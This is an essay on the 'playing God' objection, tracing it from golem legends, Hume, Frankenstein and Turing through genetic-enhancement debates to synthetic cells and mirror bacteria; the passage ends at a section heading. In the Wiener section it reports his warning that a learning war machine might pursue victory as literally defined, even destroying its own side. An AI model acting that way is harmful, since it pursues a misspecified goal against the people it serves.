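# The playing God objection to creating life, minds and artificial general intelligence

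## What the objection says, and its sources from the golem to early computing

The playing God objection is the claim that creating or redesigning life or minds is wrong because it oversteps a proper limit on what humans do. People have raised it against genetic engineering, cloning, synthetic organisms and artificial intelligence, often meaning different things by it. The philosophers Thomas Douglas, Russell Powell and Julian Savulescu distinguish three readings.

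On the divine-prerogative reading, the act takes over something that belongs to God alone, whatever its results. Someone who believes that only God may give life would condemn a laboratory for building a living cell from chemicals, even if the cell only made a cheap medicine. On the attitude reading, which does not require belief in God, the act expresses arrogance or a wish for mastery. A couple who chose their child's height and temperament would be at fault even if the child grew up healthy and happy. On the limits-of-knowledge reading, humans take godlike power without the knowledge to use it safely, as when a company releases an engineered microbe into a lake without knowing what it will do there. Proof that the microbe is harmless would answer this objection but not the other two. Critics of all three kinds use the word hubris, which means overreaching pride, or acting as if one had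 no limits.

The Book of Genesis contains the serpent's promise that Adam and Eve will be like gods, and the story of the Tower of Babel, which critics of AI have used. Neither is about people making a living thing, so writers on that subject usually cite the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend.

### The golem

The oldest version is a few lines in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the compilation of rabbinic law and lore from late antiquity. In *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), The Posen Library's translation of the passage, the rabbi Rava claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him and orders him back to dust. Two other rabbis study a Book of Creation every Sabbath eve until a calf appears, and they eat it.

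Charles Rubin, a political scientist, notes in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (The New Atlantis, 2013) that the Talmud doesn't openly condemn Rava, unless one reads a condemnation into Zeira's command. The surrounding discussion is about forbidden magic, and in the verse Rava quotes, human sin separates people from God. Rubin suggests that the created man's silence may therefore show that Rava's righteousness was flawed, or that he overrated what the righteous can do.

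In an early Christian text hostile to the magician Simon Magus, Simon boasts of turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh to form a boy. He calls this a nobler work than God's, because God had the easier task of starting from earth. In *Golems and God*, the historian of Jewish mysticism Moshe Idel treats the boast as a conspicuous case of hubris and contrasts it with the Jewish accounts, in which the power lies mainly in combinations of letters that a scholar learns from a book.

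Open worry about rivalry with God appears in a medieval tale that another historian, Gershom Scholem, retold in *On the Kabbalah and Its Symbolism*. Idel dates an early form of it to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. The prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son according to legend, spend three years studying the *Sefer Yetzirah*, a short work on how God formed the world out of letters. A man then appears before them with writing on his forehead that ends in *emet*, Hebrew for "truth". With a knife he scrapes off the word's first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". When Jeremiah asks why, the man tells a parable about a builder so skilled that people made him their king, then deserted him when others learned his trade. He warns that Jeremiah and Ben Sira have now done what God did, so people will desert God and turn to them. He tells them how to undo their work, and he falls to dust.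 In a thirteenth-century version, the new builders charge six groats for what used to cost a thaler, and Jeremiah concludes that one should study these matters to know the Creator's power, but never carry them out.

Scholem took the altered inscription to mean "God is dead", and thought that anyone who makes a golem is in some sense competing with God. Idel rejects both ideas. He argues that the builder in the parable is neglected by his people but does not die, so the death in the inscription must be the creature's. He also argues that Jeremiah and Ben Sira had no wish to compete with anyone, and that the danger lay in how the masses would interpret their success. Idel finds the same fear in an Arabic book on agriculture and magic, where a king protects the faith of the masses by stopping a sorcerer from making a second man.

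The parable supports Idel's reading, since it is entirely about where the crowd goes. But the author was also concerned with rivalry. Earlier in the same text, Abraham studies the book alone, and a heavenly voice asks whether he is trying to make himself God's equal. The voice then tells him to find a study partner, so he studies with his teacher Shem and learns how to create a world. Around 1300, the mystic Isaac of Acre went further by leaving out the ban and presenting Jeremiah's feat as a sign of spiritual perfection.

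Later rabbis asked what the creature was. Around 1700 Tzvi Ashkenazi, in *Chakham Tzvi* 93, considered whether a golem could count toward the quorum of ten people that Jewish law requires for certain prayers. One verse speaks of God's holiness "within the children of Israel", which seems to exclude a golem. But the Talmud treats a person who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so perhaps the handiwork of the righteous counts as their offspring. Ashkenazi concluded that a golem does not count, because Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's man if the man could have served in a quorum. He also concluded that Zeira had not committed murder, because he read the biblical law on bloodshed as covering only a human who formed inside another human. He did not ask whether Rava had done wrong in making the man. The Jewish Link (2025) reports that writers on AI now often cite the ruling.

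Ashkenazi had a family interest in the question, because tradition held that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made a golem. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, recorded how it ended, in a passage that Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* reproduces in English. The golem kept growing, and Elijah, afraid that it would destroy the universe, pulled the divine name from its forehead. It crumbled, but scarred his face as he did so. Elijah was afraid because he had made the golem without knowing how large it would get, not because he thought he had infringed God's rights.

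The American rabbi Byron Sherwin drew a permissive lesson from this material in *Golems Among Us* (2004). He held that humans are co-creators whom God intends to finish the work he began. He cites a parable in which a king leaves his servants flour, flax and grapes, then rewards the servant who made something of them and punishes the one who only guarded them. Rubin replies that Sherwin stretches his sources. The Talmudic line about becoming God's partner in creation concerns a judge who gives a true verdict, and the judge is only "as if" a partner. Most golems in the tradition are also mute and useless, so they are poor models for technology that improves the world. This is a fair criticism of Sherwin's optimism, but it does not show that the tradition forbids humans to create, and outright bans like Jeremiah's are rare in it.

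### Hume on altering the course of nature

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea of a divine prerogative in *Of Suicide*. The essay came out in 1777, the year after his death, and The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *David Hume* prints an authentic text from 1757. Hume was writing about the end of life, but he wanted to answer the familiar charge that a person who kills himself encroaches "on the office of divine providence".

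He starts from a premise his religious readers would have granted, that God governs the world through general laws and has given animals and people powers of their own. These laws and powers are all God's work, so a house that people pull down falls by providence as much as one that collapses under its own weight. God has also reserved no class of events for his own immediate action. People have to rely on their own judgment in dealing with the forces around them, and every movement they make diverts some matter from the path it would have taken. Changing the course of nature therefore cannot in itself be a trespass, because otherwise no animal could stay alive for a moment without doing wrong.

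Hume asks why human life should be an exception, when a falling tower kills a man as easily as it kills any beast, and a man's life matters no more to the universe than an oyster's. Even if God had reserved the right to decide when people die, he argues, saving a life would be as bad as ending one. A man who turns aside a stone falling on his head would be lengthening his life past the point that the laws of matter had assigned to it. Hume says it would be no crime to divert the Nile or the Danube, and he asks why it should be a crime to divert a few ounces of blood. The Romans thought it impious to redirect rivers, and the French thought it impious to inoculate against smallpox. Hume asks why building houses, farming and sailing are not impious too. In each case people use their powers to change nature, so he concludes that all these acts are "equally innocent or equally criminal."

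This is hard to answer for anyone who thinks that interfering with nature is the offense. A believer could reply that God may leave the running of the world to his creatures but reserve a single act for himself, and nothing about stones or rivers rules that out. But nothing in nature indicates such an exception, so the believer would have to find it in a command. Hume added in a note that scripture contains no command against suicide. The golem texts suggest that a command against making a man is not easy to find either.

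Hume wrote that people can still wrong one another and displease God in that way, so we have to examine an act's effects. His argument does little to answer the other readings of the objection. Someone may divert a river out of vanity or flood a town by mistake, and the fact that rivers are not God's private property excuses neither.

### *Frankenstein* and the fault of its maker

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818 and revised it in 1831. Victor Frankenstein, a student of natural science, builds a creature from dead tissue, brings it to life and flees from it in disgust. The creature horrifies people wherever he goes. Over the following years he kills Victor's young brother, closest friend and bride.

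Most people think Victor's crime was making the creature at all, and Shelley's preface to the 1831 edition supports that view. She describes the waking dream that gave her the story and says that any human attempt "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would be supremely frightful, which is an appeal to divine prerogative. Victor's regrets are closer to the attitude reading. He had imagined a new species that would bless him as its creator, and he later warns a polar explorer against being a man "who aspires to become greater than his nature will allow." The 1931 film added a line in which Frankenstein says he now knows what it feels like to be God, and the science writer Philip Ball traces the modern catchphrase to that film.

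The French philosopher Bruno Latour offered a rival reading in *Love Your Monsters* (2011), arguing that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it. Much of the novel fits this reading. The creature begins gentle. He learns to speak by listening to a poor family through a wall, and he secretly gathers firewood for them. He turns against humankind only after the family drives him away. When he confronts his maker, he says "I ought to be thy Adam", and Victor admits that he felt for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were." Even in the 1831 preface, the terrified maker rushes away from his work, hoping that its spark of life will go out.

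If Victor's crime was making the creature, nobody should try it again, but if it was deserting the creature, someone who is ready to care for the result may try. Victor says as he dies that where he failed "another may succeed". The killings follow from the rejection, which supports Latour's reading. A defender of the older reading can reply that the desertion was no accident, because a man who works alone and in secret for his own glory has not prepared to bring anyone up. Neither reading quite covers the episode in which Victor agrees to make the creature a mate, then tears her apart half-finished. Like Elijah of Chelm, he is afraid of what he cannot predict, in this case that the pair will breed a race that endangers all of humanity.

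A century later the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in *Daedalus* (1924) that no great invention, "from fire to flying", had escaped being "hailed as an insult to some god." He added that new chemistry and physics look like blasphemy, and new biology looks like perversion. Taking the milk a cow makes for her calf and letting it rot into cheese, for example, would seem indecent to anyone not used to the idea. Haldane was preparing his readers for bigger shocks, including children grown outside the womb, which he imagined arriving in 1951. His history is a good reason to distrust initial disgust, but it is a weaker argument than Hume's, because people can also get used to things they should have refused.

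### Machines that think and learn

The British mathematician Alan Turing addressed the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed to test whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. He listed nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine and put the "theological objection" first. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Strictly speaking, this is a claim about whether machines can think, and it doesn't forbid anyone from trying to build one that does.

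Turing rejected the whole argument, but he replied in theological terms. He said it restricts God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and could do the same for a machine. He answered the charge of trespass by comparing people who built such machines to parents, who are not "irreverently usurping His power of creating souls" when they have children. In both cases, he argued, humans provide a dwelling and God provides the soul. Hume had made a similar point about his own birth, which he traced to a long chain of causes that included the voluntary actions of men.

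A believer who thinks that parents make the body and God gives the soul will find Turing's comparison with parents hard to resist, because the engineer claims no more than parents do. The believer can still say that God told people to multiply and never told them to build minds. Turing himself called his reply speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him, since people had once quoted scripture against Galileo. The comparison is also weaker against the limits-of-knowledge reading of the objection, because people have long experience of how children turn out and none with thinking machines. Turing said very little about that worry, and offered consolation instead of a refutation to those who felt that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful.

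Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the dread seriously. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which grew out of lectures at Yale, he considered machines that learn and machines that reproduce themselves. A checkers program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it, and Wiener asked whether a creator, even a limited one, can play a real game against his own creature. He called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, the clay servant that Rabbi Judah Loew supposedly made to defend the ghetto. (The familiar version of that legend goes back to a literary forgery of 1909, according to Rubin in The New Atlantis.) Scholem made the same comparison a year later at the dedication of a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute, according to the National Library of Israel's *The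 Maharal's Robot*.

Wiener did not think that building such machines was a sin, and he wanted to break the taboo against discussing God, humans and machines together. He reserved the word "sorcery" for people who would use automation for private profit or to unleash nuclear war, and he harshly criticized people who hand a decision to a machine to escape responsibility for it. His deeper fear was that learning machines would follow instructions as literally as the magic charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive that sum as compensation for their son's death. He warned that a machine that had learned to fight from war games would pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even if that meant exterminating their own side, unless they had included survival in the definition.

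## Genetic engineering and human enhancement, 1970 to 2011

### Ramsey and Fletcher

In the 1960s some leading biologists began to discuss redesigning people. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted women to use sperm banks stocked by outstanding men, and his colleague Joshua Lederberg wrote about human cloning. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, answered them in *Fabricated Man* (1970), writing that "men ought not to play God before they learn to be men." He added that once they have learned to be men, they will not play God, so he was not just asking scientists to wait until they were wiser. For Ramsey, learning to be human meant accepting that one is a creature with a body and limits one did not set.

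Ramsey drew those limits with two principles, according to *Genetic Medicine*, a review of the debate by the Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick (1972). McCormick explains that Ramsey believed God had joined sexual love and procreation, so people may not have children apart from the union of marital love. On this ground Ramsey rejected donor insemination, in vitro fertilization (IVF) and cloning. In a nearly pure form of the divine-prerogative reading, he wrote that men who separate love from procreation "usurp dominion over the human", when they rightfully have dominion only over the animals.

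Ramsey also held that nobody may expose a person to an experiment they have not agreed to and do not need. Creating the first cloned child would be such an experiment, so scientists could never find out by moral means whether cloning was safe. People who worry about the limits of knowledge usually want more research before anyone acts, but Ramsey thought the necessary research was itself wrong. He did not oppose genetic medicine in general, and would have allowed drastic genetic surgery on a sick child if it added no risk to what the child already faced. But he thought couples likely to pass on Huntington's disease should avoid conceiving until such surgery was free of risk, if necessary by "using three contraceptives at once."

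McCormick agreed with nearly all of these judgments, but he doubted that the principle about love and procreation came straight from God's design. Ramsey kept defending it by predicting what would happen if people ignored it, for instance that cloning would depersonalize human beings. If the principle depends on such predictions, evidence can count against it. Nobody has tested the prediction about cloning. But more than ten million children have been born through IVF since 1978, and long-term studies by the psychologist Susan Golombok found that parents who used IVF were at least as warm and involved as other parents. Ramsey could still say that a good outcome doesn't excuse the risk doctors took with the first child.

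Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopal priest and ethicist, took the opposite side. In a 1971 article that McCormick quotes at length, he wrote that "man is a maker and a selector and a designer", and concluded that laboratory reproduction is more human than sexual reproduction because people choose and control it. He would support cloning if it served the greatest good of the greatest number. In *The Ethics of Genetic Control* (1974), he accepted that people play God and said the real question was which God they were playing.

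McCormick replied that careful planning shows only that a human being is acting, not that he is acting humanely. The Third Reich planned its crimes carefully. He also complained that Fletcher never explained who would decide what the social good was, or how cloning would serve it. These are serious gaps. Fletcher had given reasons to think that control over reproduction is not a sin, but he gave no argument for his view that it is good in itself.

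### The 1980 letter and *Splicing Life*

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium engineered to break down oil. Within days the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference protested in a joint letter. They asked who would control new forms of life and whether companies should decide how to use them based on profit. They also pointed out that nobody can recall an organism that reproduces by itself, whereas a government can ban a harmful pesticide. "Those who would play God will be tempted as never before," they wrote. They wanted President Jimmy Carter to arrange a broad public inquiry and Congress to revise the patent laws, but they did not ask for a ban on the research.

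The President's Commission, a federal body on medical ethics, took up the request and published *Splicing Life* in 1982. The commissioners asked the three organizations behind the letter to appoint scholars who could explain the theological basis of their concern. None of these scholars supported the divine-prerogative reading, which holds that gene splicing as such takes over powers that belong to God. They described humans as, in some sense, co-creators with God, who have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit and must answer for the harm they do.

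The commissioners then considered what else people might mean by "playing God". One possibility was interfering with nature, but they argued, much as Hume had, that a doctor who prescribes eyeglasses does that too. They added that some religious thinkers believe only God can break natural laws, and would therefore consider it hubris even to suppose that scientists could. Another possible meaning was crossing the lines between species, which breeders already do when they produce mules and tangelos.

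The commissioners took two worries about mixed species more seriously. Mules are sterile, but some engineered hybrids might reproduce and pass on their makers' mistakes. Scientists might also create partly human animals, and people might use them as slaves. The mental abilities that made such creatures useful would also make it harder to justify enslaving them. The commissioners concluded that the fear in these cases is that humans have godlike powers without godlike knowledge and wisdom, and they called this the "rational kernel" of the objection. On this view, gene splicing would be wrong only if its consequences were bad, and the warning against playing God was a reminder that people are poor at predicting consequences. The commissioners found no reason to stop the research, but recommended permanent oversight by a body that scientists would not dominate.

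Reading "playing God" as a warning about the limits of human knowledge suited a government commission, because regulators can act on it by requiring animal tests and monitoring. But this reading did not satisfy everyone who had used the phrase. In 1983, about 60 Christian leaders asked Congress to prohibit the engineering of human germline cells, which pass their genes to later generations (*Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*, Christianity Today, 1983). The commissioners had asked only for especially close scrutiny of such work. The leaders ranged from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine Sojourners.

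The philosopher Georgiana Kirkham later argued in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'* (2006) that treating the objection as a warning about risk misses what people mean by it. She cites a British survey about food technology in which 70 percent of people called genetic engineering morally wrong and only 27 percent called it frightening. She also notes that people can think someone has played God even when everything turns out well. In her view, the objection is about the agent's character, and the person who makes it is asking "what sort of person would want to do that".

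Kirkham traces this question through a long Western argument about art and nature. In Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale*, Perdita refuses to plant streaked gillyflowers because human art had a share in making them. King Polixenes tells her that nature produces the art that improves nature. Perdita agrees but still won't plant them. The commissioners' point about eyeglasses is a modern version of Polixenes's argument, and many people, like Perdita, are unmoved by it. Perdita compares the flowers to a woman who paints her face to attract a man, and Kirkham takes this to mean she distrusts the purpose behind the flowers more than the technique.

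The survey shows that many people object for reasons other than fear, but it doesn't show that they object because they see a vice in scientists. Kirkham also reports a reviewer's objection that we may need to know where a limit lies before we can call someone proud for crossing it. She answers that people with no religion also use the phrase "playing God", so an interpretation based on hubris fits more of the people who use it. She may be right about how people use the phrase, but her answer doesn't tell us which ambitions are excessive.

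### *Beyond Therapy* and respect for the given

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a second presidential body, the President's Council on Bioethics, tried to say which ambitions are excessive. The report dealt with healthy people who use biotechnology to choose their children's traits, build muscle, improve memory or mood, or live longer. The Council, led by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, reviewed the familiar concerns about safety, fairness, access and coercion, then turned to those it considered essential, beginning with hubris.

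On this point the Council followed one of its members, the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel, who had warned of "hyperagency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. The Council thought that someone who treats the world as raw material in this way misunderstands it, even if the technology works perfectly, because we made neither nature nor our own talents. It thought that anyone who appreciated this would act with more humility and restraint.

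The Council then admitted a large gap in this argument. Nature has also given us smallpox, malaria and cancer. People may learn from gratitude for what is given that some things are not theirs to alter, but they cannot learn from it which things to accept, improve or fight. The Council concluded that the given can guide us only if human nature contains something good that deserves respect for its own sake, and not merely because it was given.

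This concession changes the argument a great deal, because the objection no longer has to rely on the given. The Council went on to look for that good in the dignity of human activity, personal identity and a full human life. A person who values those things could object to a memory pill because it damages them.

### Sandel's case against perfection

Sandel had first made his argument in a paper for the Council. He developed it in a 2004 essay in The Atlantic and then in a short book of 2007, as The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement* recounts. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, begins by rejecting some popular objections. Parents who choose a child's genes do not take away the child's freedom to choose them, because nobody chooses his own genes. Nor is a genetically improved athlete's advantage unfair in some new way, since some athletes have always had better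 genes than others. Sandel asks what would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and open to everyone. His answer comes to this:

1. Our talents, and our children's traits, are not wholly our own doing. Sandel calls this the giftedness of life.
2. People should accept some of what they did not choose. Parents learn to do this because they cannot choose their children, and Sandel borrows the theologian William F. May's phrase for the attitude, "openness to the unbidden".
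3. Parents who design a healthy child's traits express and encourage the opposite attitude, a drive to mastery.
4. Parents who have a disease cured do not, because medicine lets the child's natural capacities flourish.
5. If enhancement became routine, people would become less humble, would bear responsibility for far more of what happens to them, and would feel less solidarity with the unlucky.
6. Enhancement is therefore morally objectionable, even when it is safe, fair and freely chosen.

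Sandel illustrates the growth of responsibility with a basketball player who misses a rebound. Today the coach can blame him for standing in the wrong place, but one day the coach may blame him for being too short. His argument about solidarity starts from insurance. Healthy people pay for the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill, and if genetic tests could predict this, those with good genes would leave the insurance pool. In the same way, Sandel argues, successful people share with others because they know their talents are a matter of luck. If they came to think of their talents as achievements, they would see less reason to share.

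This last prediction conflicts with Sandel's reply about freedom. A child whose parents paid for her mathematical talent has done no more to earn it than a child who was born with it, so she has just as much reason to share what it brings her. The prediction is more plausible for adults who enhance themselves, although they too would be lucky to be able to afford it. People might still forget that they were lucky, as many rich people do now, but enhancement would not be the cause of that mistake.

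Growth hormone, one of Sandel's own examples, is the easiest test of the contrast between cure and enhancement. Suppose one boy will be very short because his body makes too little of the hormone, and another because his parents are short. The same injections would help both. Sandel would approve of treating the first boy and object to treating the second, who is healthy. But neither the boys nor their parents chose the boys' heights, so the reason for judging the two cases differently has to come from the idea of health rather than from giftedness.

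In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Sandel distinguished treatment from enhancement by arguing that health is a bounded good. Parents can want a healthy child without entering a contest, he argued, since nobody tries to become a champion at being healthy, but a family that wants a taller child than the neighbors has no point at which to stop. This argument works well against a father who wants a basketball star. It works less well against parents who only want to spare their son ridicule and would stop at average height. They are not trying to master anything, and they want much the same thing as the parents of a boy with growth hormone deficiency.

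### Kamm, Buchanan and Dworkin

In "Is There a Problem with Enhancement?" (2005), the philosopher Frances Kamm criticized the objection that enhancement expresses a desire for mastery. She argued that most people who want enhancement seek some good, such as a better memory, and want control only as a means to it. Even if someone wanted control for its own sake, that might be a flaw in his character, but it would not make his act wrong. For example, a researcher who develops a malaria vaccine because he loves power over nature may not be admirable, but he should certainly still develop it. Kamm also rejected the claim that parents who choose traits are failing to accept their child. She argued that there is no child to accept before conception, and that people who look for certain qualities in a partner can still love the person they find unconditionally.

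Kamm's point about motives is convincing, and it also counts against Kirkham's reading of the phrase. Knowing what sort of person would want to do something does not tell us whether anyone may do it. Sandel replied in the book that he had never claimed that everyone who enhances a child wants mastery, or that such a motive is a sin no benefit could outweigh. He was concerned with a habit of mind that a whole society might acquire. He argued that people who keep altering themselves to meet the demands of a competitive world lose the will to change that world. This reply avoids Kamm's objection, but a problem with a society's habits does not show that the parents of one short boy do wrong when they accept the injections.

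Allen Buchanan had worked on *Splicing Life* as a staff member of the President's Commission, and Sandel had criticized him in 2004 for his tolerant view of voluntary eugenics. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan accepted that people have reason to appreciate what they did not choose, but argued that other reasons can outweigh it. Pointing out that enhancement may erode this appreciation does not show that the harm is greater than the benefits. Buchanan also doubted that people would run out of chances to practice openness to the unbidden. Parents who chose their child's height will still be surprised by her temperament, her friends and her illnesses.

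Sandel can answer that Buchanan has misunderstood what kind of reason giftedness is. In Sandel's view, a person who treats it as one item in a list of costs and benefits already regards the world as something to arrange to his liking. There is some truth in this, since a parent who calculated how much unconditional love to give would have missed the point of it. But Sandel himself weighs giftedness against other goods when he accepts that doctors may cure disease, and when he says that parents must shape their children as well as accept them. If other goods can outweigh giftedness in these cases, he needs to explain why a large enough benefit should not outweigh it elsewhere, such as protection against a disease that nobody has yet caught.

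In an essay in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin explained the fear of playing God. He argued that much of morality depends on a boundary between what people choose and what happens to them by chance. We blame people for their choices and commiserate with them over their luck. When a new technology turns luck into choice, people no longer know whom to blame for what. Dworkin thought people feared genetic engineering because of this uncertainty about right and wrong, not because they had seen that it was wrong. He thought they should work out new standards and go on, because refusing would be cowardice in the face of the unknown.

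Sandel agrees that the boundary would move, and he describes how in his remarks about the basketball coach. He can say that Dworkin mistakes a lasting loss for temporary confusion, because parents who are responsible for everything about their children have a heavier burden than parents who can blame fate. But parents cannot escape the burden by declining to choose. Once growth hormone exists, parents who refuse it for a short son have also made a decision, and he may hold it against them. Only a rule or custom that reserved the drug for children with a disease could relieve parents of that burden. By the time Sandel's essay appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved growth hormone for healthy boys who would otherwise stay under five feet three inches.

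## Synthetic life and whether the argument holds together, 2008 to 2026

### The Venter cell

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics laboratory, announced that its scientists had made a bacterium with a genome built from chemicals. They had made a slightly altered copy of the genome of one species of *Mycoplasma* and put it into a cell of another species, whose own DNA they had removed. The cell then grew and divided under the control of the new genome.

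Newspapers reported that Craig Venter, the institute's founder, had created life, and many added that he was playing God. An Italian bishop, Domenico Mogavero, called imitating God's power of creation "an enormous risk that can plunge men into a barbarity", according to *Word selection affects perceptions of synthetic biology*. But Venter's team had synthesized only the genome, and the rest of the cell, including its membrane, came from a living bacterium.

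The philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer argues in *'Are You Playing God?'* (2016) that scientists have long encouraged this confusion to get attention. In 1970 the British scientist James Danielli combined the nucleus, membrane and cytoplasm of three amoebae and announced "the first synthetic cell". A few days later he told reporters that such work was dangerous and that governments should control it.

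President Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine the Venter cell. In *New Directions*, published that December, the commissioners concluded that the team had not created life from chemicals alone, because it had needed an existing cell. They advised the government to let the research continue under "prudent vigilance", which meant watching for risks as the field developed.

### From manipulating life to creating it

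Two German philosophers, Joachim Boldt and Oliver Müller, argued in *Newtons of the Leaves of Grass* (2008) that synthetic biology crosses a line that genetic engineering does not. A genetic engineer changes a few traits of an existing organism, which Boldt and Müller called *manipulatio*, while a synthetic biologist hopes to make a new form of life, which they called *creatio*. They feared that people who see nature as a blank space will want to fill it with inventions. They also disliked the field's comparisons of DNA to Lego bricks and organisms to machines, because these might, in the very long run, weaken people's respect for higher forms of life.

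The Protestant theologian Peter Dabrock answered the charge of playing God from within Christianity, arguing that God calls humans to create and to do so responsibly. This is close to the co-creator idea that religious scholars had presented to the President's Commission in 1982. A believer who accepts Dabrock's argument can still blame a company for making an organism carelessly, but has no objection to creation itself.

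Schummer's history also makes it hard to argue that only God may make simple living things. For most of history people thought that flies, worms and mold arose from dirt and moisture, and the Roman poet Virgil explained how to produce bees from dead cattle. In 1589 the Italian scholar Giambattista della Porta published detailed instructions for generating animals, and the censors in Rome allowed it. According to Schummer, religious objections to making life in a laboratory began only in the nineteenth century, when people came to accept evolution. If humans descend from microbes, someone who makes a microbe is repeating the first step in the creation of humankind.

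### The comparison test

Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, asked whether the line between *manipulatio* and *creatio* matters. They call an organism artificial if people built all its core parts from simple non-living chemicals, following a design, or if it descends from one built this way. Even an exact copy of a wild bacterium would be artificial if someone built it from chemicals, and so would all its descendants. A genetically modified tomato is not artificial, because it comes from living tomatoes. The Venter cell is artificial only if the genome is a bacterium's one core part, which many biologists would deny.

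In their comparison test, they check whether a reason against making an artificial organism applies any less to deriving one from existing life that is identical except for its history. Suppose a chemist builds a bacterium from scratch, and a geneticist produces an identical one by editing a wild strain. If creating artificial life is a special moral problem, some reason against what the chemist did must be weaker or absent in the geneticist's case.

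The limits-of-knowledge reading fails this test, they argue, because an organism's danger depends on how it interacts with other organisms and its surroundings, and the two bacteria behave the same way. An artificial version of a harmless dairy microbe would be much safer than a natural strain of anthrax. A critic could reply that artificial organisms will be more dangerous on average, since a designer starting from scratch can depart further from known life. Douglas and his colleagues think the opposite is more likely. Predators and parasites need special adaptations, which they evolve through long contact with their victims, so a very strange organism would probably be bad at attacking us. It would also be unlikely to compete with existing species for their niches. As for the worst case, smallpox and Ebola already exist, and someone could make them deadlier. Even if most artificial organisms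 were dangerous, that would be no reason not to make a harmless one.

They treat the attitude reading the same way. An act expresses the attitudes of the person who does it, and the chemist may be modest while the geneticist is arrogant. Even if most people who built organisms from scratch were arrogant, that wouldn't count against a scientist who did it without arrogance to make a cheap drug.

An objection that applies equally to both dishes might still be a good objection to both. Sandel, for instance, would condemn parents who designed a healthy child by any technique, so he could accept the whole argument without changing his mind. Douglas and his colleagues also set aside the divine-prerogative reading, which is the one most likely to pass their test. Someone who believes that God alone may turn non-living matter into life has a reason to condemn the chemist but not the geneticist. Hume's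 and Schummer's arguments make it hard to find support for that belief, but the comparison test does not refute it.

The test works better against Boldt and Müller's fear about respect for higher life. Douglas and colleagues reply that people value other beings mainly for their mental capacities, not just for being alive. Few people think we owe anything to the bacteria on our skin. If biologists built a human embryo from chemicals and it grew into a person, she would have the same rights as anyone else. Tzvi Ashkenazi had reasoned the other way about the golem, holding that killing it was not murder because it had not formed inside a human being.

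### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Venter signed it, as did John Glass, who had worked on the 2010 cell. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and the signatories thought that nobody could for at least a decade.

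Their main worry is that immune systems, which recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells need and did not reliably provoke antibodies. The immune system normally clears away the bacteria that regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria might multiply, even without the adaptations that ordinary pathogens need to infect a particular host. The viruses that kill other bacteria could not infect them, and they could live on common nutrients that have no handedness. The signatories could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

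If they are right, an organism's strangeness can make it more dangerous. Douglas and his colleagues considered how badly equipped an alien microbe would be to attack us, but not how poorly we could resist it. Smallpox is also a poor guide to the worst case, because it infects only people. The warning is uncertain, since nobody can study an organism that doesn't exist, and mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of the food around them. But most of the signatories started out as skeptics. One of them, the geneticist George Church, told Wired in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us.

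The comparison test still works. Evolution could never turn an ordinary bacterium into its mirror image, but Adamala and colleagues think engineers might one day do it step by step. A mirror bacterium made this way would be as deadly as one built from chemicals, so the danger comes from the reversed molecules, not from how people made them.

Douglas and his colleagues had also assumed that scientists could make harmless artificial organisms without helping anyone to make dangerous ones. That assumption now looks doubtful, because once someone can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, the same method should work with mirror parts. This is a reason to watch research on artificial cells more closely than, say, cattle breeding, but a weak reason to stop it. The signatories wanted most of the research to continue. They asked governments and funders not to allow work aimed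 at mirror bacteria, and wanted to prevent anyone from making a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

Scientists largely agreed. Two of the signatories reported in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work toward mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The US National Academies had also begun an inquiry. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but preventing it was proving harder than one might think, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

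Without accusing anyone of playing God, the signatories described a specific way people could do great harm with an organism they did not understand. Several of the signatories gave up a long-term ambition because of this risk.

### Two repairs

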